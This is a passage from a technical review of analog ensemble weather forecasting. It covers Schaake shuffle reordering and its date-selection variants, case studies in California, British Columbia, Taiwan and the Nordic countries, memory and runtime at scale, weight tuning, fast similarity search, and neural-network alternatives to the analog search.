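Reordering cannot improve or harm the forecast for any single place. Cervone and Calovi point out in *schaakeShuffle*, the documentation of a version written for analog ensembles, that it leaves bias and root-mean-square error unchanged. In the test by Clark and colleagues, the shuffle recovered almost all of the observed correlation between stations, between variables and from day to day. *The Schaake Shuffle technique to combine solar and wind power probabilistic forecasting* describes a use in energy forecasting. Each wind and solar plant has its own 20-member forecast,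 and after reordering, the matching members can be added to give 20 possible values of the region's total output.

The shuffle is flawed, though, because it copies the correlation of the observed *weather*, while the members of a forecast should have the correlation of the forecast *errors*. The output of the ten wind farms might vary from day to day with a correlation of 0.9 because the same fronts cross all of them. If the model forecasts most fronts well, the remaining errors are more local, with the correlation of 0.6 assumed above. A shuffle based on ordinary past days would then give the total a spread of 191 MW instead of 160 MW, which is much better than 63 MW but still about a fifth too wide. Shrestha, Robertson and colleagues (2020) found that the shuffle also cannot guarantee reliable totals over time if successive values in the uncorrected forecasts are much more or less strongly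 related than successive observations.

Rain causes a further difficulty because dry days all have the same value, zero, so they tie in rank. If it rains on 30% of the past dates, a 50-member ensemble has about 35 tied ranks, according to *Comparative Evaluation of Three Schaake Shuffle Schemes* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018). When today's forecast is for heavy rain almost everywhere, the program has to arrange many of the wet members at random, which loses part of the pattern again.

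### Choosing better dates for the shuffle

Both problems are smaller if the past dates had weather like today's forecast. *A similarity-based implementation of the Schaake shuffle* (2015) therefore uses dates on which the past forecasts resembled the current one. In effect, this adds a second analog search, over the whole region, that supplies only the order of the members. The method can only use dates that have past forecasts, though, and observations often go back much further.

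The minimum-divergence Schaake shuffle needs only observations. Scheuerer, Hamill and colleagues (2017), in *A method for preferential selection of dates in the Schaake shuffle approach*, look for a set of past dates on which the observed values, taken together, are distributed like today's corrected forecast at every place and lead time. They measure the mismatch at one place and lead time with an integral:

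divergence = ∫ (F_H(x) − F_f(x))² dx

F_f(x) is the forecast probability of a value no higher than x, and F_H(x) is the share of the chosen dates with a value no higher than x. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same. The quantity to minimize is the sum of the divergences over all places and lead times.

They worked with rain and temperature in four California river basins, for lead times up to 15 days. The selection starts with all dates within 45 days of today's calendar date in 60 years of observations, which makes 60 × 91 = 5,460 candidates. The program then narrows them down:

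1. It calculates the range that should contain the temperature with 99% probability at each place and lead time, and discards the dates whose temperatures fall outside these ranges most often. About 500 dates remain.
2. For each remaining date, it calculates what the total divergence for rain would be without that date.
3. It drops the dates whose removal lowers the total most, then repeats the calculation with the rest. Nine rounds reduce the set to 420, 340, 270 and so on, down to 60.

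There are about 10⁷⁸ possible sets of 60 dates out of 500, too many to try them all. For temperature and wind, a simpler version is enough. *Comparison of multivariate post-processing methods using global ECMWF ensemble forecasts* (2022) describes one that keeps the dates whose observations fall inside enough of the 99% ranges, then draws the required number from them at random.

Scheuerer and colleagues tested the shuffle on forecasts from 1985 to 2010, leaving out each year in turn. The local distributions came from regressions rather than analogs, but the shuffle works the same way with either. The table gives the CRPS skill score (0 for climatology, 1 for a perfect forecast) of 60-member ensembles for total three-day rainfall averaged over a basin.

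| Basin | January, standard | January, minimum divergence | October, standard | October, minimum divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian River | 0.261 | 0.287 | 0.257 | 0.296 |
| Eel River | 0.264 | 0.284 | 0.275 | 0.304 |
| American River | 0.232 | 0.253 | 0.250 | 0.272 |
| Merced River | 0.221 | 0.248 | 0.207 | 0.234 |

Carefully chosen dates helped in all four basins. In January on the Russian River, 11 members with these dates scored 0.268, slightly higher than 60 members with the standard shuffle. Streamflow forecasts made from the reordered rain and temperature improved too. The gain was very small for temperature averages, and it faded for rain after about a week. By then the forecast distribution is close to climatology, so ordinary dates already resemble it.

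A centre with a dynamical ensemble can instead copy the order of that ensemble's members. In California, this worked about as well as minimum divergence for three-day totals in the first days but worse later, and it was mostly worse at reproducing the differences in rain between parts of a basin. Over the US mid-Atlantic region, however, Wu and colleagues found that the dynamical ensemble's order captured the spatial variability of rain best for the first three days, followed by dates chosen by analogy and then by ordinary dates. The California areas were small and mountainous, and a coarse global model may not represent them well. An analog ensemble that starts from a single run has no such order to copy, so it has to rely on past dates.

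### Analogs, shuffle and neural network in British Columbia

Sha, Gagne and colleagues (2022), in *A Hybrid Analog-Ensemble-Convolutional-Neural-Network Method for Postprocessing Precipitation Forecasts*, combined these steps for British Columbia, where mountains complicate the rain and stations are scarce. They started with the ensemble mean of US global forecasts of three-hourly precipitation, up to seven days ahead, and processed it in three stages:

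1. An analog search produces an ensemble for each place and lead time, with ECMWF's ERA5 reanalysis in place of observations.
2. The minimum-divergence shuffle arranges the members into sequences of maps.
3. A convolutional neural network, which applies small learned filters across a map, corrects the remaining bias in each sequence using the local climate and terrain.

*Post-processing precipitation forecasts in British Columbia using deep learning methods* (Sha, 2021) adds a final stage that sharpens the maps to a 4 km grid. Sha trained the network for this stage on detailed rain analyses of the contiguous United States and applied it to British Columbia without further training, because no comparable data existed there.

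Sha and colleagues tested the three-stage method against station measurements from 2017 to 2019. Its CRPS skill score was roughly 10% higher in relative terms (about 0.22 instead of 0.20, for example) than those of a bias-corrected version of the US ensemble and of other analog methods. For heavy rain, its Brier skill score was 0 to 60% higher than with other analog methods, depending on the region, and the gains grew with lead time. The shuffle only reorders members, so it cannot have raised the scores at single stations. Those gains must come from the network or from differences in the analog search. The shuffle helped with the seven-day totals, where the method also did well in heavy rain, and produced more realistic rain patterns in individual cases.

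### Whole rain maps in Taiwan

The shuffle restores a pattern that the separate searches broke up. The alternative is to search for whole maps and keep them intact, as Hamill and Whitaker did within small squares. Chang, Toth and colleagues (2024) did this for all of Taiwan in *Statistical Postprocessing of Week-1 and Week-2 Precipitation Forecasts over Taiwan*. They found the 20 past dates with the most similar forecasts and used the 1 km rain maps observed in those weeks as the ensemble. Each member is a map of rain that actually fell, so its pattern is realistic without reordering.

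The forecasts came from a US global ensemble with a 1° grid, which ran once a week, and the predictand was the total rain over days 1 to 7 or days 8 to 14. The distance compares both the ensemble mean x and the ensemble spread s at L grid points:

D = √( (1/L) Σ (x_now − x_past)² + (1/L) Σ (s_now − s_past)² )

Including the spread slightly improved the probabilities. The search area was much larger than Taiwan, because only large-scale features are predictable a week or two ahead.

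Chang and colleagues tested the method on forecasts from 1999 to 2020, drawing the analogs from the same part of the year in the other years. The observed rain was below every member of the raw ensemble in 33 to 49% of cases and above every member in 7 to 14%. In a reliable ensemble, each would happen in about 9% of cases with 10 members and about 5% with 20. The analog ensemble had a nearly flat rank histogram. For the probability of more than 50, 100 or 150 mm of rain in a week, the raw forecasts were worse than climatology at almost every probability level, while the analog forecasts had skill at all of them.

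Users such as reservoir managers also wanted a single map. Averaging 20 maps produces one that is too smooth, because the heaviest rain falls in a different valley on each map. In summer and in the early-summer rainy season, the average almost never reached the amounts that occur in the wettest 15% of cases. Probability matching restores these amounts. The program ranks the grid points by their average rain, then gives each point the amount at the same relative position in the ranked amounts from all members at all grid points.

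For example, suppose one member has 0, 10 and 50 mm at three points and another has 40, 10 and 0 mm. The averages are 20, 10 and 25 mm, and the pooled values in order are 0, 0, 10, 10, 40 and 50 mm. The point with the highest average gets the highest pooled value, 50 mm. The next gets the fourth of the six values, 10 mm, and the driest gets 0 mm. This restores the 50 mm peak and places it at the point with the highest average rainfall.

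The next table shows how much of the variance in observed rain the single maps explained.

| Season | Days 1–7, raw mean | Days 1–7, analogs with matching | Days 8–14, raw mean | Days 8–14, analogs with matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | 6.8% | 17.6% | 2.9% | 9.6% |
| Winter half-year | 13.7% | 44.9% | 7.3% | 41.0% |
| Early-summer rains | 2.0% | 16.8% | 2.9% | 10.9% |

The winter figures hardly fall from the first week to the second, which suggests that much of the gain comes from placing rain correctly over the terrain. The northeast monsoon drops its rain on the same slopes every winter, and the coarse model smooths and misplaces the mountains. An average of observed winter maps would also put the rain on those slopes, so a comparison with that average would have shown more clearly how much the forecast itself contributes. Forecasters in Taiwan still had a practical reason to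 switch to the analog maps in 2021, because their earlier method corrected the amounts but not the misplaced pattern. One product forecasts runs of dry days for farmers who make hay.

Using the same past dates for the whole map gives a poorer match at each place, because close matches become scarcer as the area grows. The archive has about 270 candidates for the early-summer season (13 weekly forecasts in each of 21 years), so a 20-member ensemble uses more than 7% of them. Some of those 20 weeks may fit one end of the island well and the other badly, whereas separate searches could pick better dates for each end.

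The whole-map approach suits Taiwan because the island is small and its weekly totals depend on a few large-scale features, such as the strength of the monsoon. Chang and colleagues found that 7 years of forecasts worked almost as well as 14, although 3 years were too few. Hourly wind over a continent has far more independent features, so separate searches followed by a shuffle are the better choice there, even though the resulting ensemble members never occurred as a whole.

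### Adjusting past maps with a generative model

A third approach keeps whole past maps, but they no longer have to match well because a neural network adjusts them afterwards. *Efficient Analog-Initialized Latent Transport for Spatially Coherent Probabilistic Downscaling* (Miralles, 2026) uses this approach to turn ECMWF's global analyses into 20-member ensembles on a 2.5 km grid over the Nordic countries. The ensembles cover 81 variables, including six-hour rainfall, as well as wind, temperature and humidity at 12 levels.

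A first network predicts a single detailed map from the global data. The residual is the difference between this map and the regional analysis on each training date. The archive holds the residuals of 1,000 dates between 2020 and 2023. For a new case, the program compares a 32-number summary of the large-scale weather with that of every stored date and draws 20 dates at random from the 64 closest. Each drawn date provides the starting point for one ensemble member. Like the error-based ensembles for the solar wind and for tropical cyclones, the method adds past errors to today's prediction, but here each error is a whole map with all variables from the same moment.

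A generative network then changes each residual in 20 small steps until it fits the current weather. Because it starts from a pattern that has occurred, the network does not have to create the whole spatial pattern from random noise, as such networks usually do. It works on a compressed version of the maps, so the computation can run on one graphics processor.

When Miralles tried pools of 12 to 64 dates, the larger ones gave better scores, with the gains levelling off between 32 and 64. Drawing from more than 6% of the archive would be a loose search for an ordinary analog ensemble, but here the network probably makes up for the poorer matches, and the larger pool adds variety.

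Miralles tested several starting points on 32 cases from 2025, training a separate network for each. Matched residuals gave lower errors and a lower CRPS than plain random noise or residuals from random dates. The network also improved on the unadjusted matched residuals. However, random noise with a realistic spatial correlation gave a lower CRPS than the analogs. The analogs were better only at reproducing how much variation the maps contain at each spatial scale. Whether to start from analogs therefore depends on whether a user cares more about accuracy at each point or realistic detail in each member.

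On the full test of 96 cases, the ensemble's CRPS was lower than the single map's absolute error for all 81 variables, and 54% lower for rain. That is an easy standard to beat, because a single map cannot express uncertainty. The rain ensemble was too spread out overall, yet its 90% ranges contained only about 85% of the observed values, and the highest humidities at some levels were 40 to 60% too high. The test used analyses as input instead of forecasts, so the spread represents the missing local detail but not the errors that a forecast accumulates over several days.

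## Memory and runtime at scale

Searching each place and lead time separately makes the forecast maps spatially inconsistent, but it also makes the method easy to run on many processors, because the searches are independent. The demands on memory and runtime come from the archive, which the program has to store and read through for every new forecast. This is trivial for a few dozen weather stations. A national grid needs some planning, and tuning the weights there takes either a supercomputer or a shortcut.

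### The size of the archive

The archived forecasts take up:

storage = places × lead times × predictors × days × bytes per number

Fanfarillo and colleagues ran their test on 50 grid points around State College, Pennsylvania, using daily runs of the North American Mesoscale Forecast System (NAM), a US regional model. Each run has 53 lead times, hourly at first, then every three hours up to 84 hours. With four predictors, 365 days and 8 bytes per number, the formula gives 31 MB, or 930 MB for thirty years of forecasts. Fanfarillo and colleagues report about 30 MB and 900 MB, respectively.

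Their figures cover both the forecasts and the observations. The formula still matches them if both sets hold four variables in 4-byte rather than 8-byte numbers, because twice as many numbers at half the size take the same space. The 30-year figure is hypothetical. They found that the NAM's configuration changed about once a year, so 30 years of forecasts from one version would require reforecasts.

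*A Scalable Solution for Running Ensemble Simulations for Photovoltaic Energy* (Hu, Cervone and colleagues, 2022) describes a much larger case, with analog forecasts at 27 hourly lead times for the 56,776 points of the NAM's 12 km grid that cover the contiguous United States. The last two rows of the table are estimates for a similar grid, with 60,000 points, five predictors and 8-byte numbers.

| Archive | Places | Lead times | Predictors | Days | Forecasts take up |
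|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania, 1 year | 50 | 53 | 4 | 365 | 31 MB |
| Pennsylvania, 30 years | 50 | 53 | 4 | 10,950 | 930 MB |
| US grid at 12 km, 2 years | 60,000 | 27 | 5 | 730 | 47 GB |
| US grid at 3 km, 2 years | 960,000 | 27 | 5 | 730 | 760 GB |

The observations take up less memory than the forecasts because forecasts for the same moment, such as a 30-hour forecast from one day and a 6-hour forecast from the next, can share one stored observation. Two years of hourly observations of one variable for the 12 km grid would take about 8 GB.

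A large server can hold 47 GB in memory, but few can hold 760 GB. Storing 4-byte numbers halves both figures with no meaningful loss, because weather forecasts are accurate to only a few digits. The program can also avoid holding the whole archive in memory by loading the 0.8 MB of forecasts for one grid point, running the 27 searches for that point and then moving on to the next.

Weather centres store forecasts run by run, with a whole map in each file, so collecting two years of values for one point means opening 730 files or more. The archive has to be rearranged once so that all the values for a point are stored together.

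### The time for one day's forecast

To forecast one day on the 12 km grid, the program compares today's run with 730 past runs at 60,000 places and 27 lead times. With five predictors and a window of three successive times, this takes 60,000 × 27 × 730 × 5 × 3 squared differences, or about 18 billion. The number grows in proportion to the length of the archive, so a ten-year archive would need five times as many.

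In *MASS-UMAP*, Franch, Jurman and colleagues (2019) timed a direct search through 220,050 weather radar images of 64 × 64 pixels on a single processor core. Comparing a sequence of three images with the whole archive required 2.7 billion squared differences and took 9.6 seconds. A sequence of 24 images required 21.6 billion and took 84 seconds. Both searches ran at roughly 270 million squared differences per second. At that speed, the national forecast would take a little over a minute on one core.

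The Pennsylvania forecast takes about 0.04 seconds with one year of data and 1.3 seconds with 30. Fanfarillo and colleagues estimate that a trained network that replaces the archive is faster once the archive exceeds about a year. For 50 places, though, it saves about a second.

They also point out that processor speed has increased much faster than memory speed. A scan does very little arithmetic on each number it reads, so it may spend much of its time waiting for data. Adding cores to one machine then helps only until they use all of its memory bandwidth.

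Three refinements reduce the work without changing the result:

- **Reusing differences.** The squared difference between two runs at hour 15 belongs to the windows centred on hours 14, 15 and 16. A program that calculates it once and uses it three times needs about 6 billion squared differences for the national grid instead of 18 billion.
- **Partial sorting.** The program needs the 21 closest past forecasts, not a ranking of all 730. It can keep a list of the best 21 so far and compare each new distance with the worst of them. If the past forecasts come in random order, only about 95 of the 730 ever enter the list. The other 635 need a single comparison each.
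- **Stopping early.** The distance is a sum of terms that are never negative. If the wind term alone exceeds the 21st-best distance so far, the program can skip the temperature and the other predictors for that date. Mueen, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *The Fastest Similarity Search Algorithm for Time Series Subsequences under Euclidean Distance*, note that this trick dates from 1994 and that the saving depends on the data. In the worst case there is none.

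Hu and colleagues also save time by searching once for all the variables needed to simulate a solar panel's output, which are sunlight, temperature, wind and the reflectivity of the ground. They take all four values from the same past dates, which cuts the searching to a quarter and keeps the variables consistent, since each combination has occurred. But the weights then have to suit all four variables together.

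### Tuning the weights

Tuning takes far more computation than forecasting because the program repeats a long series of forecasts for every combination of weights. A year of forecasts on the national grid requires 365 × 18 billion, or 6.5 trillion, squared differences, which take nearly seven hours on one core. Repeating the year for all 1,001 combinations of five weights requires 6.5 quadrillion, which take about nine months.

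Most of this work is repetition, because the weights enter the metric only at the end. For one past forecast, the distance is:

distance = w₁T₁ + w₂T₂ + … + w₅T₅

Tᵢ, the term for predictor i, is the square root of its summed squared differences, divided by σᵢ. It does not depend on the weights, so the program can calculate the five terms once and store them. For each new set of weights, it then needs only five multiplications and additions per past forecast instead of 15 squared differences and five square roots, which cuts the arithmetic to about a third.

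Ordering the weight combinations so that each differs from the last only by moving 0.1 from one predictor to another reduces the work further, because only two of the five terms in the sum change. The arithmetic then falls to about an eighth of the original. The real saving is smaller because the program still has to select the closest 21 analogs and calculate the score for every combination.

Storing the terms for the whole grid would take about 17 TB. But for one place and lead time, the terms for 365 forecasts and 730 past runs take only 11 MB, and the program can discard them before it moves to the next place or lead time.

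A much larger saving comes from tuning at only a few places. Hu and colleagues tested 8,001 combinations of weights, seven fewer than the 8,008 that exist for seven predictors in steps of 0.1. They probably left out the seven that put all the weight on one predictor. Tuning every one of the 56,776 points was out of reach, so they compared two ways of choosing about 70:

- **Nearest point.** They spread 71 points evenly over the country, 4.5° apart in latitude and 3.5° in longitude, and gave every other grid point the weights of the nearest one.
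- **Same regime.** They grouped the grid points into 15 regimes by elevation, yearly sunlight, temperature and cloud cover, tuned the weights at 70 points drawn at random from the regimes, and used the results throughout each regime.

The next table shows the root-mean-square error, in watts, of the power forecast for a 300 W panel in the hours around noon in 2019. The "observed" power is itself simulated from the NAM's analyses.

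| Area | Uncorrected model | Equal weights | Nearest point | Same regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contiguous United States | 98.4 | 86.3 | 84.6 | 82.5 |
| Hot, dry climate zone | 88.3 | 71.7 | 77.1 | 70.9 |

The analog search with equal weights lowered the error by 12%, and tuning by regime lowered it by a further 4%. But in the hot, dry zone, the weights from the nearest tuned point did worse than equal weights. Some of the 71 points were poor representatives of the area around them, and one bad choice affected a rectangle several hundred kilometres across. Tuning by regime avoided most of this problem because each regime groups places with similar weather. However, three of the smallest regimes had only one sample point each, and there the nearest-point weights did as well as the regime weights or better.

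### Splitting the work between processors

Since the searches are independent, a program can give each processor core its own set of grid points, as the Parallel Analog Ensemble, a software package by Hu, Cervone and others, does. The cores then don't need to exchange data. If the work is split by lead time instead, a core that handles nine lead times has to read eleven, because the window reaches one step to either side. Both methods produce the same forecasts as a single core and take the same total amount of computing.

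Hu and colleagues ran the package on Cheyenne, a supercomputer at NCAR. They divided the country into areas and processed them in parallel with the RADICAL Ensemble Toolkit, a program that starts and tracks large numbers of separate tasks.

| Job | Tasks | Cores | Hours | Core-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning the weights at about 140 points | 48,006 | 7,200 | 1.31 | 9,400 |
| Forecasts and power simulations for 2019 | 198 | 5,508 | 4.28 | 23,600 |

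The analog search probably used very little of this computing time. With seven predictors and an archive that grew from two years to three, the forecasts for 2019 need about 11 trillion squared differences. At the speed Franch and colleagues measured, these would take 11 core-hours out of 23,600. Even if the search ran a hundred times more slowly, it would take about 5% of the total. The same method gives an estimate of around 100 core-hours out of 9,400 for the tuning. The remaining time must have gone on other work, such as simulating 11 types of solar panel for each of the 21 ensemble members, and on reading and writing files. The project produced more than 110 TB of data. Some cores may also have been idle because the areas differ in size.

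These two jobs show that the method can occupy thousands of cores, but not how efficiently it uses them. Measuring that would require running the same job on, say, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 cores. Balasubramanian, Turilli and colleagues (2017) ran such a test of the toolkit in *Harnessing the Power of Many*. The time to run 8,192 tasks fell in proportion as the number of cores rose from 1,024 to 4,096. But those tasks were molecular simulations of about ten minutes each that read very little data. An analog search reads a lot of data, so disk speed might limit it.

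The toolkit adds delays of up to about 80 seconds, which also makes it unsuitable for tasks shorter than a few minutes. The daily forecast for the whole country takes about a minute on one core, so dividing it into thousands of tasks would make it slower. A single machine with a few dozen cores is enough for everyday forecasting. A supercomputer is worth using for tuning, or for producing years of past forecasts at once.

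### Computing fewer places

Temperature changes little across a plain but a lot at a mountain front or a coast. A program can therefore search for analogs at a few places, interpolate between them, and put most of the places where the map changes sharply. Balasubramanian and colleagues built such a method, which they call the Adaptive Unstructured Analog algorithm:

1. Choose some starting locations at random and compute the analog ensemble there.
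2. Interpolate to the rest of the map and estimate where the error is large.
3. Add locations in those areas and compute their ensembles.
4. Repeat until the error falls below a threshold or the computing time runs out.

Nobody knows in advance how many rounds this will take. On a supercomputer, each round would normally wait in the queue as a separate job. The toolkit avoids this by running all the rounds within one reservation.

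A test of the method used a map with 262,972 possible locations and computed only 1,800 of them, or 0.7%. It compared the method with adding the same number of locations at random, in 30 repeats from the same starting points. The error fell faster when locations were chosen adaptively, and some areas of the map looked closer to the truth. The test did not include a search at every location, so it shows that adaptive choice is better than random choice but not how much accuracy is lost through interpolation.

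In rough terrain, the forecast is certain to lose some local detail, which is one of the main advantages of the analog ensemble. A hollow between two computed points gets the average of their temperatures, and the observations from the hollow go unused.

Interpolation can also make the ensemble too narrow. Suppose the ensembles at two computed points each have a spread of 2 °C, and the program averages their members in pairs to get the ensemble halfway between them. If the paired members come from unrelated dates, the averages have a spread of only 2/√2, or about 1.4 °C. Sorting the members at each point by value before averaging prevents this, because it pairs low values with low values and high values with high ones.

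### Grouping and compressing the archive

Another approach is to sort the archive in advance so that each search covers only a small part of it. The k-means method divides the past cases into k groups of similar ones and represents each group by its average. The search then compares a new case with only the k averages and uses the observations from the closest group as the ensemble. If 730 past forecasts form 35 groups of about 21, each search takes 35 comparisons instead of 730.

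Balsa, Rodrigues and their co-workers tested this for hindcasting, which here means reconstructing missing measurements at one weather station from those at nearby stations. In *Using analog ensembles with alternative metrics for hindcasting with multistations* (2020), squared error was 3% to 30% lower with the k-means version than with the 2011 metric. Balsa, Rodrigues and colleagues (2022) found the k-means version at least 15 times faster on one core, with no change in accuracy. It was still faster when both programs used several cores, but by less.

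One possible reason a cruder search does as well or better is that squared error rewards smooth estimates, and a large group gives a smoother average than a small set of close matches. *Parametric study of the analog ensembles algorithm with clustering methods for hindcasting* reports that better parameter choices alone reduced the systematic error by 13% and the random error by 5% on the same data.

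Fixed groups lower the resolution of probability forecasts, because every forecast in a group gets the same ensemble, even if it lies at the edge and its best matches are in the next group. Searching the neighbouring groups as well would recover most of the loss but would be slower.

The groups also depend on the weights, so tuning the weights requires new groups for each combination. For a single forecast a day, forming the groups would take longer than the search it replaces. Grouping is worthwhile when the same archive is searched a great many times, as when reconstructing a long series of missing measurements.

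Compression shortens each comparison but does not reduce the number of comparisons. The usual metric compares only about 15 numbers (five predictors at three times), so principal component analysis offers little benefit. Cutting the 15 numbers to five would make the search at most three times faster. It would also mix the predictors, so the user could no longer weight them separately.

To search for similar sequences of whole radar maps, Franch and colleagues compressed each image from 4,096 pixels to five numbers with UMAP, a method that places similar images close together. This reduced their archive from more than 5 GB to 6.5 MB. The program searched the compressed archive for the 500 closest sequences, then re-ranked them using the full images. On 1,226 test sequences, the matches were about as close as those found using 20 principal components and much closer than those found using five.

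For sequences of three images (15 minutes), the whole procedure took 1.2 seconds, 8 times faster than the direct search. For 24 images (two hours), it took 2.3 seconds, 36 times faster. However, the search is approximate, and with 20 principal components, the 500 sequences or images it selects can differ considerably from the true top 500. In the tests on single images, the two lists had only about 80 images in common on average.

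### The Fourier-based search

In *An ultra-fast way of searching weather analogs for renewable energy forecasting*, Yang and Alessandrini (2019) found that Mueen's Algorithm for Similarity Search (MASS) was about 100 times faster than a direct search on 20 years of hourly weather measurements. MASS is an exact method, unlike grouping or compression.

It slides a short series q, with m values, along a long series x, with n values, and calculates the distance at every position. The squared distance at position i can be split into three sums over j:

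Σ(qⱼ − xᵢ₊ⱼ)² = Σqⱼ² + Σxᵢ₊ⱼ² − 2Σqⱼxᵢ₊ⱼ

The sum of the qⱼ² is the same at every position. The sum of the squared x values is easy to update, since moving one step adds one square and drops another. Only the sum of products is slow to compute directly, because it takes m multiplications at each of the n positions. The fast Fourier transform can compute this sum at all positions together by converting both series into frequencies, multiplying them, and converting the result back. This takes time proportional to n log n, whatever the length of q, while a direct search takes time proportional to n × m.

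The advantage of MASS therefore depends on the window length, which the paper's abstract does not give. For a short window, a direct search should be faster. Mueen and colleagues report 8.9 seconds for MASS on a series of 100 million values, which scales to about 16 milliseconds for the 175,000 values in 20 years of hourly data. The table compares this time with that of a direct search at the speed from the radar test.

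| Window | Direct search | MASS | Gain from MASS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 2 ms | 16 ms | 0.1 times |
| 1 day | 16 ms | 16 ms | none |
| 1 week | 110 ms | 16 ms | 7 times |
| 30 days | 470 ms | 16 ms | 30 times |
| 100 days | 1,560 ms | 16 ms | 100 times |

The two speeds come from different machines, so the break-even point could be half a day or two days, but it is very unlikely to be three hours. By this estimate, a hundredfold gain needs a window of about 100 days, which would be an odd choice for an analog ensemble. A more plausible explanation is that the direct search in the comparison ran slowly. A loop in an interpreted language such as R or Python can easily take 100 times as long as the same loop in a compiled one.

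In their radar study, Franch and colleagues put MASS at 20 times faster than a direct search of the compressed images. But MASS took 1.0 second for a three-image sequence, while a direct search of the compressed archive needs only 3.3 million squared differences, which should take about 0.01 seconds at the speed they measured on the full images. The compression probably accounts for the whole gain over the full-image search.

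MASS also calculates a distance for every hour of the record, while the analog ensemble needs to compare a 3 pm forecast only with past 3 pm forecasts, of which there are about 7,300 in 20 years. With a three-hour window, a direct search needs 22,000 squared differences per predictor, which take less than 0.1 milliseconds, and MASS would be nearly 200 times slower.

The standard version of MASS rescales every window to the same mean and spread before comparing them, so winds of 16, 17 and 18 m/s would perfectly match winds of 6, 7 and 8 m/s. Weather forecasters need the separate version from Mueen and colleagues that compares the actual values. Franch and colleagues had a similar problem with rare matches that had the right shape but were shifted by a constant, and their second ranking moved these to the bottom of the list. Because the analog ensemble's metric takes a separate square root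 for each predictor, the program also has to run MASS once per predictor and then add up the weighted results.

MASS is a good choice for long windows, such as when searching for past weeks whose hourly measurements resemble those of the past week. Yang and Alessandrini call it free from the curse of dimensionality, which is true of its runtime. But close matches are still much rarer for a week of hourly values than for three hours, because a week has many more independent features.

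## Learned similarity and generative replacements

Searching for analogs requires an archive and a similarity metric with suitable weights, and neural networks can replace either one. A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, which training changes step by step to reduce a penalty called the loss. Fanfarillo and colleagues trained a network to generate plausible observations directly, so forecasting no longer requires the archive. Hu and colleagues kept the archive and trained a network to identify which past forecasts are similar to the current one.

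### Generating observations instead of looking them up

The members of an analog ensemble are a sample from f(y | x), the distribution of the observation given the forecast. Fanfarillo and colleagues instead drew their sample from a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that learns to generate data that fit a given condition. The data here are observed wind speed, wind direction, temperature and pressure, and the condition is the forecast wind speed.

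The network's encoder receives an observation and the matching forecast and summarizes them in a few latent numbers, z. For each number, it produces a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the program draws the number from the normal distribution they define. The decoder receives z and the forecast and tries to reconstruct the observation. Since the decoder already has the forecast, z is most useful if it holds information the forecast lacks, such as whether the wind was stronger or weaker than usual after a forecast of that kind.

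The loss has two terms:

loss = reconstruction error + β × KL

KL = ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − ln σⱼ²)

The reconstruction error is the mismatch between the decoder's output and the real observation. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's bell curves are from a standard one with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 0 for a latent number whose curve matches the standard one and 0.82 for one whose curve has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. The factor β weights the KL term and is normally 1.

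The KL term is needed because a real forecast has no observation to encode yet, so the program uses only the decoder and draws z from a standard normal distribution. The decoder can handle these draws only if z covered roughly the same range in training.

In an invented example with one latent number, suppose the decoder has learned that

wind = 0.8 × forecast + 1.2 × z

For a forecast of 7 m/s, draws of −1.0, 0.2 and 0.9 give winds of 4.4, 5.8 and 6.7 m/s. Fanfarillo and colleagues made 21 draws for each forecast to form a 21-member ensemble. Generating the ensemble takes the same time regardless of the length of the training archive.

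### Latent collapse

This kind of network often fails in training because the decoder learns to ignore z. Before the encoder is trained, z is little more than noise, so the decoder does better using the forecast alone. Storing information in z then no longer helps, and the encoder can bring the KL term to zero by always producing the standard bell curve. In the example, the factor 1.2 would shrink to 0, so all 21 members would be 5.6 m/s and the ensemble would have no spread.

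Fanfarillo and colleagues saw this collapse from the first epochs (passes through the training data) when they kept β at 1. Setting β to 0 for the first epoch and to 1 afterwards helped a great deal. With β at 0, the encoder is not penalized for storing information, so z is already useful to the decoder when the penalty begins. Cyclic annealing, a published technique that moves β between 0 and 1 several times, worked even better. Their best schedule had one epoch each at 0 and 0.5, followed by 50 epochs each at 1, 2 and 4.

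### A one-week test

They trained the network on NAM forecasts from June 2017 through May 2018 for their 50 grid points in Pennsylvania, using the NAM's own analyses as observations. They compared the network with a 21-member analog ensemble on the first seven days of June 2018.

The analog ensemble had a lower mean squared error over all lead times and a lower CRPS at almost all of them, although the confidence intervals overlapped at some. Its spread rose and fell with its error as the lead time changed, while the network's spread hardly varied. On average, the gap between squared error and variance was smaller for the network (0.05 against 0.10), but users cannot tell from a constant spread which forecasts are difficult. Neither rank histogram was flat, because the analog ensemble forecast too little wind and the network too much.

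For the other three variables, the network did better on pressure and worse on wind direction, and it failed on temperature. This is unsurprising, since its only input was the forecast wind speed, which carries little information about temperature. Fanfarillo and colleagues had tried giving the network all four forecast variables, but the results were worse. The analog ensemble benefits from the same variables, so the network probably had too little training data to use them well.

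The test is too small to show how far the network trails the analog ensemble. If the grid points are 12 km apart, as on the NAM's national grid, all 50 lie within an area of about 110 by 50 km. Most weather systems would cover the whole area, so the week-long test contains about seven separate situations. Fanfarillo and colleagues also chose the network's size using that week, which would normally favour the network and so makes the analog ensemble's lead more convincing.

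The networks for all 50 points take up less than 7 MB, about a quarter of the size of the one-year archive. They are 100 times smaller only when compared with the hypothetical 30-year archive. If other places needed networks of the same size, a national grid of 60,000 points would need about 8 GB. A single network for many places might be far smaller, but the experiment did not test this. Fanfarillo and colleagues suggest using the network where power is scarce and there is no internet connection. A small model that needs no archive would be useful there even if its forecasts were slightly worse.

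### Learning which forecasts are similar

*Machine Learning Weather Analogs for Near-Surface Variables* (Hu, Cervone and colleagues, 2023) describes Deep Analog, a method that still builds the ensemble from past observations but chooses the analogs with a similarity metric learned by a neural network. The idea came from FaceNet, Google's face recognition system, according to Penn State's *Machine learning technology boosts analog weather forecasting*. Such systems convert each photograph into a short list of features and compare the lists instead of the pixels. Two pictures of the same person should have similar lists even if the lighting differs.

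Deep Analog uses a neural network to find similar past forecasts. The network takes 227 NAM variables at successive times, usually three, for a total of 681 numbers, and converts them into a list of 20 features. It is a long short-term memory network, which reads the times in order and carries information forward from one to the next. Deep Analog converts the current forecast and every past forecast this way, calculates the Euclidean distance between the lists with equal weights, and uses the observations from the closest past forecasts as the ensemble. Comparing 20 features takes about as long as comparing five ordinary predictors at three times, so the daily search is no slower than with ordinary predictors.

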